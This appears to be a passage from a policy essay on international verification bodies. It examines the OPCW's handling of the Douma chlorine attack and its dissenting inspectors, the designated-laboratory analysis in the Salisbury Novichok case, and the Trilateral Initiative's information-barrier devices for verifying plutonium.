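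When a mandate needs renewal, its supporters have to win the vote. The JIM's supporters had 11 or 12 of the Council's 15 votes and still lost. If the mandate had been permanent, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members to close the JIM, and the draft Russia backed won only four votes.

A standing mandate can still be reformed. UNSCOM also had a mandate with no expiry date, and the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in 1999. Because the mandate would not expire, members had to agree on a successor before ending it, so the legal authority to inspect never lapsed, even though Iraq refused to admit inspectors.

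The OPCW could answer India's concern without adding an expiry date. Independent reviewers could examine the IIT's methods and a sample of its case files every few years. The dates would be fixed in advance so that no state could time a review to follow an unwelcome report. The team would continue unless two-thirds of the members voting chose to end it, the same majority that was needed to create it.

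Members should also decide when the work in Syria is finished. Anthony counted 33 incidents that the IIT could investigate in 2020, and the IIT's five reports cover seven attacks. A published list of the remaining cases, with reasons for pursuing or dropping each, would let the investigation end because its work was complete.

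## The dispute inside the OPCW over the Douma attack

Independent reviewers would have been especially useful to the OPCW after the attack on the Syrian city of Douma in April 2018. Two of its inspectors disputed its findings. The OPCW investigated them for breaking confidentiality rules but did not examine whether their objections were valid. A second OPCW team later re-examined the attack and blamed the Syrian air force. The evidence now strongly supports the OPCW's main conclusion, but its handling of the disagreement is much harder to defend.

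### The attack and the first investigation

Dozens of people died on 7 April 2018 in Douma, a besieged opposition stronghold on the outskirts of Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets in response. Syria and Russia said that rebels had staged the attack. All five governments had taken a public position before OPCW inspectors saw the site, which they reached about two weeks after the attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*.

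The Fact-Finding Mission examined two yellow gas cylinders. One was on a rooftop terrace, above a hole into the room below. The other lay on a bed in a different building, apparently after crashing through the roof. In an interim report in July 2018, the Mission said that tests had found chlorinated compounds but no nerve agent.

The final report followed on 1 March 2019. The Mission had used witness interviews, environmental and biomedical samples, and toxicological and ballistic analyses, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW Issues Fact-Finding Mission Report on Chemical Weapons Use Allegation in Douma* (2019). The Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. It called the cylinders only a "possible" source of the gas, as Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) notes. The Mission had no autopsy records or samples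 from the bodies, so it did not say which chemical had caused the victims' symptoms.

### The inspectors' complaints

Both dissenters were OPCW veterans who had once led inspection teams. Ian Henderson joined in 1997 and Brendan Whelan, a chemist, in 1998. Each left for several years and returned at a lower grade.

Henderson's complaint was about the cylinders, which he thought had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. If he was right, rebels had probably staged the scene. The Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who disputed chemical attacks blamed on Assad, published his leaked engineering assessment in May 2019.

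Whelan's main complaint was about toxicology. In June 2018 he and two colleagues consulted German military toxicologists. Maté (2026), a journalist who has championed the inspectors for years, writes in *‘Highly Protected’* that the experts thought the deaths did not fit chlorine poisoning. The victims appeared to have collapsed in piles in the middle of two rooms without trying to escape, and had foamed heavily at the mouth. The head of the OPCW's laboratory at the time noted that the experts had also raised the possibility of a staged attack.

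The final report did not mention this consultation. Whelan also complained that it left out the important fact that levels of certain chlorinated chemicals in the samples from the site were no higher than in the natural environment (Whelan (2026)).

The third complaint was about how managers changed the drafts. Whelan wrote most of the first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. Maté says that senior officials then tried to issue a replacement that falsely claimed evidence of a chemical attack, and that Whelan stopped them by emailing a protest. The OPCW instead released a 34-page interim report. One of the leaked documents, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), is a draft from June of that year.

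Al-Bab, a website that has long criticised the dissenters, sees nothing odd in the shorter version, because Whelan's draft had left important questions open. Its article *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) also points out that the draft listed a "non chemical-related incident" as only one possible explanation for the deaths and did not rule out a chemical attack.

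In a January 2020 statement to members of the UN Security Council, Henderson said that by the time of the interim report the team had serious doubts that a chemical attack had occurred. According to the United Nations (2020) summary, he did not consider himself a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

Two of Henderson's other claims are directly relevant to capture. He said that the core team that drafted the final report included only one person who had gone to Douma, a paramedic. The United States had already bombed Syria over the attack when, according to Henderson, a three-person American delegation briefed the investigators on 5 July 2018 and presented what it considered proof of the attack.

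### The OPCW's answers

Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said in 2019 that the final report left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the Mission's remit (SABC News). This was a weak reason because only the government's side flew aircraft over Douma, so a finding that the cylinders had fallen from the air would have pointed at a perpetrator just as clearly. The Mission had also consulted three outside experts, in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy, about the same cylinders.

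The OPCW gave better reasons for distrusting the assessment after it investigated the leak. Arias opened that inquiry in July 2019. Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that his deputy led it with the help of two outside investigators. They interviewed 29 people. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B".

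The investigators found that Henderson had contacted engineering companies without permission. When the Mission's leader told him to stop, he secretly recruited university professors and led them to believe the OPCW had officially engaged them. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but a forensic analysis found documents and images in the OPCW's most sensitive category. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

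The investigators accused Whelan of discussing equally sensitive information with staff after he left the OPCW. Neither man cooperated on the investigators' terms, and they could not establish who had leaked the assessment.

In February 2020 Arias told member states that the two inspectors "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". He called their conclusions wrong, but the inquiry he was presenting had not tested them. The Secretariat acknowledged this in its reply to questions from Syria, published with the *Note Verbal* (2020) from the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW. It said the scope of the investigation "was not to assess the content of the information". *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), an opinion article, had already criticised the inquiry for this.

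Arias also played down the inspectors' roles. He said Henderson was a liaison officer in Damascus who temporarily helped the Mission but was not a member of it. He said Whelan was a member but never left the Damascus command post because he lacked the training for fieldwork. Syria replied that the OPCW's notification of 27 April 2018 had named Henderson as part of the team for certain visits. The Secretariat did not explain the notification and repeated that Henderson was not a member.

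What Henderson had seen matters more than his formal status. He had taken measurements at one of the two locations and helped to process the cylinders. But he and Whelan both stopped working on the case in the summer of 2018, and the Mission did most of its analysis in the seven months before the final report, so neither of them had seen all the evidence they were disputing.

### The second investigation

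The IIT, the OPCW's attribution team, reopened the case in January 2021 and published its report, OPCW (2023), two years later. The team used 66 witness interviews, 70 samples, satellite images and ballistic tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. It concluded that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit, had dropped both cylinders. One hit the top of a three-storey building, burst and released chlorine that killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name.

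The IIT also tested rival explanations and found no support for claims that rebels had planted the cylinders and bodies, or that the gas had come from a nearby rebel warehouse.

Its account of the building helps explain why so many people died. Chlorine is heavier than air, so it sank into the basement, where some residents were sheltering from air strikes. Others knew that chlorine sinks and went upstairs, towards the leaking cylinder. Arias said the basement and the upper floors both "were lethal places to stay", according to the UN News article *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*.

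A toxicologist consulted by the IIT thought the symptoms were, overall, consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. This partly answers the German experts, since such concentrations could disable people before they escaped. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos of the dead. If he is right, the OPCW should give the public a direct reply about the foam.

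### Settled points and open complaints

A chlorine cylinder dropped from a helicopter is by far the best explanation of the deaths in Douma. Two OPCW teams reached compatible conclusions, and the second had looked for evidence of staging. Henderson's assessment was probabilistic, and the toxicologists' doubts were about the cause of death, on which the 2019 report had made no finding. The main reservation is that both teams worked for the same organisation, and Syria and Russia did not cooperate with the second.

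Some of the dispute about process is also settled. The OPCW confirmed to a tribunal that detailed information from toxicology experts "was not included in the Final Report". This establishes the omission but not the motive, although Maté presents it as an admission of a cover-up. The OPCW says that Whelan confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report. That weakens the claim that the interim report was false, but he had left before the Mission wrote the final report.

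No independent body has examined these complaints:

- Why the final report left out the German toxicologists' opinion.
- Who rewrote the draft of June 2018, and on whose orders.
- Whether managers kept the inspectors who had been to Douma away from the final drafting.
- What the American delegation told the investigators, and whether it affected their work.

On the last point, the Secretariat told Syria only that the Executive Council had asked all members to share relevant information. It did not confirm the meeting or say who had drafted the final report. Syria also asked the OPCW to release the three outside experts' engineering reports with the names removed. Syria was the main suspect and not a neutral critic, but releasing the reports would have let other engineers compare them with Henderson's work. The Secretariat's reply did not address this request.

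Investigators cannot avoid contact with governments, which hold satellite images and intercepts they need, but that contact should at least be disclosed. The IIT's 2026 report on Kafr Zeita includes an annex on the team's dealings with Syria but mentions its meetings with other states only in general terms (OPCW). A similar annex for every government would show who had briefed the team and when.

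### The duty of secrecy

Secrecy protects the states and companies that admit inspectors. A chemical firm will not open its plant if a rival can learn its formulas from an inspector, and witnesses to an attack may risk their lives by talking.

The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore has an Annex on confidentiality. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it, and that it is about, designates it as confidential, or if the Director-General thinks its release could damage a state or the way the treaty works. In May 1997 member states adopted detailed rules, the Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW (1997)). The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected.

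The secrecy agreements bind staff for five years after they leave, and the staff rules and code of conduct impose a duty of discretion that also continues after employment. According to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, staff need permission to speak to the media, give talks or write about their work, and former staff may not reveal any non-public information they learned in the job.

The Director-General must investigate when there are sufficient signs of a breach, or when a member state alleges one. He must then punish any staff member who broke the rules. He can also waive the person's immunity for serious breaches, so that a national court can try the case. Without this power, an inspector who sold a company's secrets could use immunity meant to protect honest work to avoid prosecution.

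A Confidentiality Commission, appointed by the Conference, handles disputes over confidentiality breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW. A government whose secrets have leaked can use it, but an inspector who thinks a report is wrong cannot use it to have the science checked.

The IAEA's rules are similar but leave more of the detail to the Agency. Its Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work, and sets no end date for this duty. Staff agree to this in writing. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, requires the Agency to maintain secrecy rules, including procedures for breaches, which the Board approves and periodically reviews. Neither text provides for a separate commission like the OPCW's.

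The OPCW's Director-General holds all the powers over secrecy: he can classify information, authorise its release, investigate breaches and punish offenders. This works well enough when an employee steals a formula. It was a problem in the Douma case because the Director-General, Arias, was also responsible for the report that the two inspectors were criticising, and his deputy led the investigation of them.

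The rules also restricted the disclosure of scientific disagreement. The German toxicologists' opinion was classified as Highly Protected, although the OPCW could have summarised it without naming them, as it did with the toxicologist it consulted for the 2023 report. Classification may have protected the experts from harassment, but it also meant that inspectors could not lawfully tell outsiders that the experts had disagreed with the OPCW's account.

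### Whelan's case

Whelan first raised his complaint internally. He wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 and asked for a meeting. By Whelan's account, he learned that he would first have to send another letter, which the chief of cabinet would read before considering a meeting. That official had represented France at the OPCW when France took part in the missile strikes in response to the Douma attack. Someone else should have handled the request, even if the official would have been fair.

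Arias replied in June. According to Whelan, the letter answered none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan later emailed two former colleagues who had been with him in Germany, the chief of cabinet told them that Arias's instructions were to "not engage with this person". Whelan saw that message only because the OPCW submitted it to the tribunal. The OPCW counted his two letters to Arias among his offences because they contained Highly Protected information.

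The OPCW censured Whelan and, he says, barred him for life from working there. He appealed to the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003. In late 2025 the judges found that the OPCW had not followed due process. They ordered it to withdraw its decision and awarded Whelan €20,000 in moral damages. He had originally sought €350,000.

Whelan goes too far in writing that this ruling confirmed the inspectors' core allegations. As Al-Bab says, the judges did not decide whether rebels had staged the attack or whether the final report was sound. But Al-Bab is too quick to treat the result as a minor procedural matter, because the OPCW had relied on its inquiry to discredit a critic in public, and the court found that it had treated him unfairly. The inquiry's report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

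Arias had insisted that the two inspectors were not whistleblowers, a label that can bring protection from retaliation. An organisation that decides who deserves that protection has a conflict of interest, and the tribunal does not always correct it. Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization official, reported retaliation in a dispute over a report that the WHO had withdrawn within 24 hours of publishing it. An internal appeals board thought he was probably entitled to whistleblower protection. The WHO did not grant it, and the tribunal's ruling did not help him, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*.

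The tribunal can still help inspectors whose managers mistreat them. In a case against the CTBTO, it found that colleagues had subjected a staff member to workplace mobbing (Fauth, 2006, *Semi-Annual Review of ILO Administrative Tribunal Decisions*). But an inspector can win such a case without anyone checking the disputed science.

### Who can check a technical finding

| Check at the OPCW | What it covers | Can it test a technical finding? |
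|---|---|---|
| Office of Internal Oversight | Management, spending and misconduct | Not independently, because it reports to the Director-General |
| External auditor | Accounts and administration | No |
| Scientific Advisory Board | Advice on science and technology | It has the expertise, but does not routinely review investigations |
| Administrative Tribunal | The legal rights of staff | No |
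| Executive Council and Conference | Compliance, policy and budgets | They can question it, but the accused state and its allies may be members |

The political organs showed their limits as reviewers in 2023. Syria told the Executive Council that the IIT's report on Douma contained "a fabricated story" and attached its own technical observations (OPCW). Delegates could debate the report, though not rewrite it, but few could judge the ballistics, and most of their governments had taken sides years earlier.

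The Scientific Advisory Board is the best starting point because its members are independent experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Convention also lets the Director-General set up temporary groups of scientists to make recommendations on specific issues. Arias could have asked such a group to compare Henderson's assessment with the three outside studies and to consider the German toxicologists' opinion. The scientists could have signed secrecy agreements, as the outside investigators of the leak did.

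A Director-General whose report is in dispute should not decide whether it is reviewed. The Conference could require a review whenever a member of an investigation team files a written technical objection. The Board would choose the reviewers by lot and exclude nationals of the accused state and of states that had acted on the allegation. The reviewers would see the whole file and publish a short opinion next to the report. Neither they nor the member states could change the report.

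The procedure would need limits, because a government could press one of its nationals on the staff to object to every unwelcome finding. The reviewers could dismiss weak objections quickly, and the Secretariat could publish its report on time with a note that a review was under way. Some governments would quote any published disagreement as proof of fraud, but they did the same with the Douma leaks. A published opinion would at least have given other readers the OPCW's reasons.

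A criminal trial may provide the first independent test of the Douma evidence. The IIT has to preserve its information and share it with a UN body that prepares cases on crimes in Syria. If prosecutors charge someone over the attack, defence lawyers could question the OPCW's experts and call Henderson or the German toxicologists as witnesses. A trial would depend on finding a suspect and bringing them to court, which could take many years.

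## The Salisbury samples: in-house and national laboratories

When OPCW inspectors reached Douma in April 2018, the organisation was already defending its chemical analysis in another case. On 4 March someone had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Nick Bailey, a police officer, also fell ill. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed, and the British government blamed Russia.

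Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison independently. The OPCW had its own laboratory, but it gave the analysis to four national laboratories and kept their names secret.

### From Salisbury to four laboratories

A full OPCW team worked in Salisbury from 21 to 23 March. It checked the three patients' identities against photo documents, collected their blood, and took environmental samples where residue seemed likely. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) states that the team also obtained portions of samples the British authorities had taken earlier, to check the British analysis. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson* (Wilson, 2018), Britain's account to the Executive Council, states that the team reduced the risk of contamination by using only its own equipment.

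The team sealed the samples and brought them to the OPCW's laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague, on 23 March. Staff split each sample in front of a British expert and gave Britain one portion. They sent environmental samples to two designated laboratories and blood to two others. The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) confirms that the Secretariat did not tell member states which laboratories it had chosen.

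All four laboratories found the nerve agent, and their results matched Porton Down's. The OPCW sent its report to Britain on 11 April and published a summary the next day. The summary described the agent as very pure, but only the full report named it. At Britain's request, the OPCW shared the full report with every member, including Russia.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Its limit in Salisbury |
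|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Someone swapping or altering a sample after collection | It began 17 days after the poisoning |
| Splitting | One laboratory's mistake or dishonesty deciding the result | Britain received a portion to test, but Russia did not |
| Control samples | Contaminated equipment and careless or invented results | A leaked result could mislead anyone who did not know which sample was the control |
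| Unnamed laboratories | Governments putting pressure on the chemists | Outsiders could guess at least one name |
| Proficiency tests | Incompetent analysis | A good grade does not make a laboratory neutral |

The delay before the team arrived is the most serious of these limits, because British authorities controlled the sites during that time. The blood samples partly make up for this, since contaminating a doorstep is much easier than faking nerve agent exposure in three living patients. But no laboratory could have disproved Russia's suggestion that British agents had staged the poisoning.

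The analysis also could not show who made the agent. Wilson acknowledged this and based the British accusation on other evidence, including intelligence about Russian work on Novichoks, earlier assassinations and Skripal's past. McLeish's *The Skripal case* reports that in September British prosecutors charged two Russians, whom the prime minister described as military intelligence officers.

Two more people were poisoned in nearby Amesbury that summer, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. The OPCW followed a similar procedure, and its team again collected samples for two designated laboratories (OPCW).

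### Russia's claim about BZ

On 14 April Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland had found BZ and its precursors in the samples. BZ is an incapacitating chemical that can disorient people for days. Lavrov said that BZ had been in American and British arsenals but that Russia had never developed it. He thought it fitted the patients' symptoms better, and asked why the OPCW had left the finding out of its report, according to TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts' conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* (2018).

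Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) identifies two mistakes in this account. BZ is a psychoactive compound, though Lavrov called it a nerve agent, and the Soviet Union had its own variant, Substance 78. The article also notes that Lavrov confirmed the presence of A-234, a Novichok. So even by his account, the Swiss laboratory had found the type of agent that Britain had reported.

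Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General, answered four days later in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), explaining that the laboratories had found a BZ precursor known as 3Q in a control sample. The OPCW's own laboratory had prepared that sample, which had nothing to do with Salisbury. Both laboratories that received it had correctly reported the 3Q.

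A control sample contains chemicals that the organiser has chosen and the analyst has to find. Atas explains that OPCW test sets also include a blank, which is similar material with nothing added. If an analyst misses the chemical in the control, the OPCW has reason to doubt the laboratory's negative results. If the analyst finds it in the blank, something in the laboratory is probably contaminated. These checks work best when the analyst does not know which sample is which, because a dishonest laboratory could otherwise take care only with the control.

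The simplest explanation for Lavrov's claim is that Russia had obtained real results for the control and either misunderstood or misrepresented them. This would not explain why he mentioned BZ itself, since Üzümcü said the laboratories had found only the nerve agent and the control's precursor. RFE/RL also reports that Lavrov cited a laboratory document dated 27 March, although the OPCW was still waiting for results on 4 April. A laboratory may have written up its findings before sending them, or Lavrov's information may have been wrong.

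Üzümcü's explanation is much more credible than Lavrov's claim. It accounts for the presence of an otherwise puzzling chemical, and all four laboratories had found the nerve agent. But outsiders had to rely on the OPCW's account of what the control contained. Üzümcü said the full report covered the 3Q finding, so member states could check Lavrov's claim of an omission, but the public could not because the report was classified.

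### Should the accused state see the data?

Russia's ambassador to the OPCW made a better argument than Lavrov did. Shulgin (2018), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, said specialists could reach final conclusions only after seeing the chemical and spectral analysis. He claimed the Secretariat had given this material only to Britain. Üzümcü said the OPCW did not share laboratories' full reports with member states because the reports could reveal which laboratories had done the work.

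Besides data, Russia demanded access to the victims and said it would accept the conclusions of an investigation only if it took part. On 4 April its proposal for a joint inquiry with Britain won only six votes in the Executive Council. Russia was the main suspect and did not belong on the investigating team, but letting its chemists examine the measurements would have been reasonable.

The OPCW could ask laboratories to submit their data in a standard format, remove anything that identified the laboratories, and let members study the results at its headquarters. This would add little risk of spreading knowledge about the weapon, because the classified report already gave every member the agent's name and structure. An experienced chemist might still recognise a laboratory from its methods or instruments. Russia might have rejected the data whatever they showed, but other governments could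 have used them to judge its objections for themselves.

A Spiez spokesman said that the laboratory's contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, and that only the OPCW could do so. Russia had asked for the laboratories' names at the start of April, and the OPCW had refused. But the Swiss foreign ministry had already given a strong clue to Spiez's involvement on 27 March, when it said that it would await the results of investigations before deciding how to respond to Russia.

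Keeping the laboratories' names secret is still sensible during the analysis, when pressure on a laboratory could change the result. Secrecy is harder to justify afterwards if someone has publicly accused a laboratory of finding something else. The OPCW could then let a willing laboratory answer, even if this made it easier to guess who had worked on the case.

### The attempted intrusion

The day before Lavrov spoke, Dutch military intelligence stopped a Russian military intelligence team targeting the OPCW's computer network. British and other Dutch services helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Netherlands disclosed the operation in October 2018. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissed the accusations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018).

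The timing suggests a connection with Salisbury, but Dutch officials said they did not know whether there was one (Oman Observer's *Dutch 'thwart' Russian cyber attack on OPCW*). They also did not show that Lavrov's information came from this operation. TASS reported that he attributed it to the Spiez Laboratory, on condition of anonymity.

The OPCW thanked the Netherlands and noted that the host country was responsible for protecting its headquarters (OPCW (2018)). The arrangement worked, but it left the OPCW relying on British intelligence while it was checking a British accusation. A secretariat can reduce this dependence by making its own systems harder to penetrate and by storing the names of laboratories separately from their results, so that someone who broke into one system would learn less.

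### How a laboratory gains and loses its status

Any laboratory in a member state can seek designation. According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests. It must also have earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests.

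The tests imitate real investigations. A laboratory might receive contaminated soil and an organic liquid, each with a blank and a control, and have to identify the relevant chemicals in them. A scientist at Porton Down explained in Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* that laboratories have 15 days from opening the samples to report their results. The OPCW also assesses how laboratories document custody and report their findings.

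Designated laboratories must normally take a test every year. If a laboratory does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its status. In either case, the OPCW stops sending it real samples. The laboratory can return once it meets the criteria again.

Laboratories have needed a separate designation to analyse blood and other biomedical samples since 2016. This work needs more sensitive instruments and experience with biological material. A laboratory must earn two As, or an A and a B, in its last two biomedical tests. A single C is enough for suspension, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024).

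National laboratories help the OPCW run these tests. For the test that ended in early 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the results, according to OPCW (2026). Another 30 laboratories took part, five of them on a trial basis. This help saves the OPCW money and provides expertise it lacks, but it also means that governments' laboratories help grade one another. The OPCW therefore needs enough expertise of its own to catch an unfair grade.

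The tests measure competence fairly well, but they don't measure loyalty. Most designated laboratories, including Porton Down, are defence or military institutes. Another designated laboratory belongs to Russia's State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, which appears to be the institute that Wilson accused of leading the Soviet Novichok programme through its branch at Shikhany. Both laboratories could analyse a nerve agent expertly, but neither would have been a suitable judge in the Salisbury case.

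### Where the laboratories are

In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended. In August 2024 it had listed 30 in 25 countries (OPCW (2024)). The four suspended laboratories appear to be in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, whose laboratories received the only Cs and Ds in recent tests. The table below groups the laboratories by the OPCW's five regions and uses the August 2024 list for biomedical samples.

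| Regional group | Environmental: designated | Environmental: not suspended | Biomedical: not suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others, including the United States and Australia | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Asia | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Africa has no laboratory on either list, and Latin America has only Brazil's army laboratory. Both of Eastern Europe's active environmental laboratories and both of its biomedical ones are Russian, so the region's position is weaker than its four designations suggest.

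The shortage would matter most if Russia and a NATO country had another dispute like the one over Salisbury. Excluding laboratories in Russia and NATO countries would leave six of the 17 active biomedical laboratories, two in China and one each in Australia, Iran, Singapore and South Korea. Australia and South Korea are American allies, while Iran often votes with Russia at the OPCW. The Secretariat could still find two capable laboratories, but it would struggle to find two that both sides considered neutral.

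The OPCW is trying to widen the network through training and a programme that pairs laboratories so that their staff can learn from one another. Its courses in 2026 included one in Pretoria for African members and one in Madrid for Latin American members (OPCW). But short courses don't cover the cost of mass spectrometers, secure storage and specialists who may rarely see real samples. A shared regional laboratory would probably be more realistic than one in each country. It should have to pass the same tests as every other laboratory, because one admitted to fill a geographical gap would be easy to discredit.

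### What the three organisations own

The OPCW opened its Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague in May 2023, replacing the laboratory in Rijswijk. The centre cost about €34 million, most of which came from voluntary contributions. At the end of the April 2018 meeting on Salisbury, Üzümcü had asked member states to support the project.

*The verification regimes implementation* (2024) describes how the OPCW's laboratory runs the proficiency tests, prepares control samples and manages a database that helps chemists recognise relevant substances. The laboratory has not replaced the national laboratories. In January 2026 inspectors took four more samples from a Syrian site where an earlier one had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent, and they planned to send these to designated laboratories too (OPCW).

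The IAEA does more of its own analysis. Its laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, handle most of the uranium and plutonium samples that inspectors take to check states' accounts. The agency relies heavily on an outside network of about two dozen laboratories in member states and the European Commission to analyse the cloths that inspectors wipe over surfaces. Seibersdorf screens the cloths and sends them out under codes, so that the analysts do not know which country or plant they came from.

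The CTBTO has gone furthest in relying on national laboratories. The test ban treaty lists 16 that support its radionuclide stations, which look for radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. The CTBTO certifies and tests these laboratories but does not own them. If a station's filter contains a suspicious combination of radioactive substances, the CTBTO can split the filter and send the parts to two laboratories.

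| | OPCW | IAEA | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job of its own facilities | Preparing controls, running tests and training | Analysing nuclear material and screening wipe samples | Reviewing data from stations, with no radionuclide laboratory of its own |
| Outside laboratories | 29 for environmental samples, with a separate biomedical list | About two dozen | 16 named in the treaty |
| How outside laboratories join | They pass repeated tests | The IAEA qualifies them | Governments negotiated the list, and the CTBTO certifies each laboratory |

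A negotiated list spreads laboratories more evenly across countries. The CTBTO's list includes Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, and governments could agree on it more easily because they did not yet know which country might come under suspicion. But they would have to amend the list if a member built a better laboratory elsewhere. The OPCW's open competition adapts more easily but favours countries that already spend heavily on chemical defence.

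### Why owning a laboratory is not enough

The amount of routine work helps explain the IAEA's choice. Its inspectors bring back nuclear material every year, so expensive instruments and specialist staff stay busy. The OPCW's need for nerve agent analysis is much less predictable. Its new centre cost the equivalent of about two-fifths of the organisation's 2026 budget to build, and its running costs compete with inspections for funding. Governments pay for most designated laboratories anyway, to help protect their own soldiers and civilians.

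National laboratories may also know more about unfamiliar weapons. After the Salisbury analysis, Üzümcü said the Secretariat would propose adding the agent to the OPCW's database, so the designated laboratories had identified a chemical that the database did not yet include. An in-house team could acquire that expertise, but it would have to compete with defence institutes for scarce specialists and find them enough work between crises.

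An in-house laboratory is better for secrecy in some ways, since fewer people handle a sample and the ban on outside instructions covers its staff. But it concentrates the evidence in one building, where one intruder, corrupt employee or contaminated instrument could affect all of it. After the Douma dispute, critics would also have good reason to ask whether its chemists felt free to contradict the head of the organisation.

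A secretariat should have its own laboratory but should not rely on it alone when an accusation is serious. Its chemists can prepare controls, remove identifying details and recognise when an outside result makes no sense. Without them, the secretariat would have to trust national laboratories to check one another. The chemical weapons treaty already requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any samples that leave the site, so the OPCW could not lawfully rely only on its new centre.

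Two laboratories provide much less protection if their governments are close allies. The OPCW could exclude laboratories from the accusing and accused states, and require at least one laboratory to come from a country that has not publicly taken sides. An outside auditor with access to the laboratories' names could confirm, without publishing them, that the Secretariat had followed these rules.

The OPCW could also keep a sealed portion of each sample for a later challenge. An accused state could choose another designated laboratory to test it, if the laboratory was not its own and received new controls. This would have given Russia a fair way to contest the Salisbury findings without joining the investigation. It would not work in every case, because some chemicals break down quickly and a patient may have too little blood to spare.

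## Equipment that neither side has to trust: the Trilateral Initiative and the test-ban network

Inspectors can send a chemical sample to a laboratory abroad, but much monitoring equipment has to work inside the inspected state. The host may fear that equipment supplied by the inspectors will be used to steal secrets, as the American equipment reportedly was in Iraq, while the inspectors may fear that equipment supplied by the host will give false readings.

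Engineers use "certification" for the host's check that a device is safe and neither stores nor transmits secrets, and "authentication" for the inspectors' check that it measures correctly and has no hidden feature that would let a false item pass.

The host's and the inspectors' checks on a device can each undermine the other. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that certification may leave the host alone with the device, which is a prime opportunity to tamper with it. If the inspectors open it afterwards, the host has to worry that they put something inside. Both sides therefore want to handle the device last, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012).

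### A secret measurement and three lights

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments were considering placing surplus weapons plutonium under permanent IAEA verification. Converting all of it to unclassified forms first could have taken decades, so inspectors needed a way to check plutonium whose shape and composition were still secret. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), written by the head of the IAEA's office for the project, recounts that the partners considered every possible measurement method and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

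Their answer was an information barrier, a combination of shielding, software and procedures around the detectors and computers. Inside the barrier, the instruments measure the item in full, and a computer compares each result with an unclassified threshold that both sides have agreed on. Only a yes or no leaves the barrier, shown as a green or red light.

The device designed for the project, the AVNG, answered three questions about a sealed container:

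- Does it contain plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons material?
- Does it hold more than 2 kilograms of plutonium?

One detector identified the isotopes from the energies of their gamma rays. A second counted neutrons, and the computer combined both sets of data to calculate the mass. A component called the security watchdog cut the power if anyone opened a door during a secret measurement.

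A container with 2.1 kilograms of weapons plutonium produces the same three green lights as one with 4 kilograms, so the lights cannot show how much plutonium a state has given up. They also cannot show that the plutonium came from a warhead. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the partners decided not to try to verify this because doing so would have raised far greater security concerns.

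### Three days in Sarov

American engineers demonstrated a similar system to Russian visitors in August 2000. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors chose a sample for a second measurement and saw that the system shut down if someone tried to breach the barrier.

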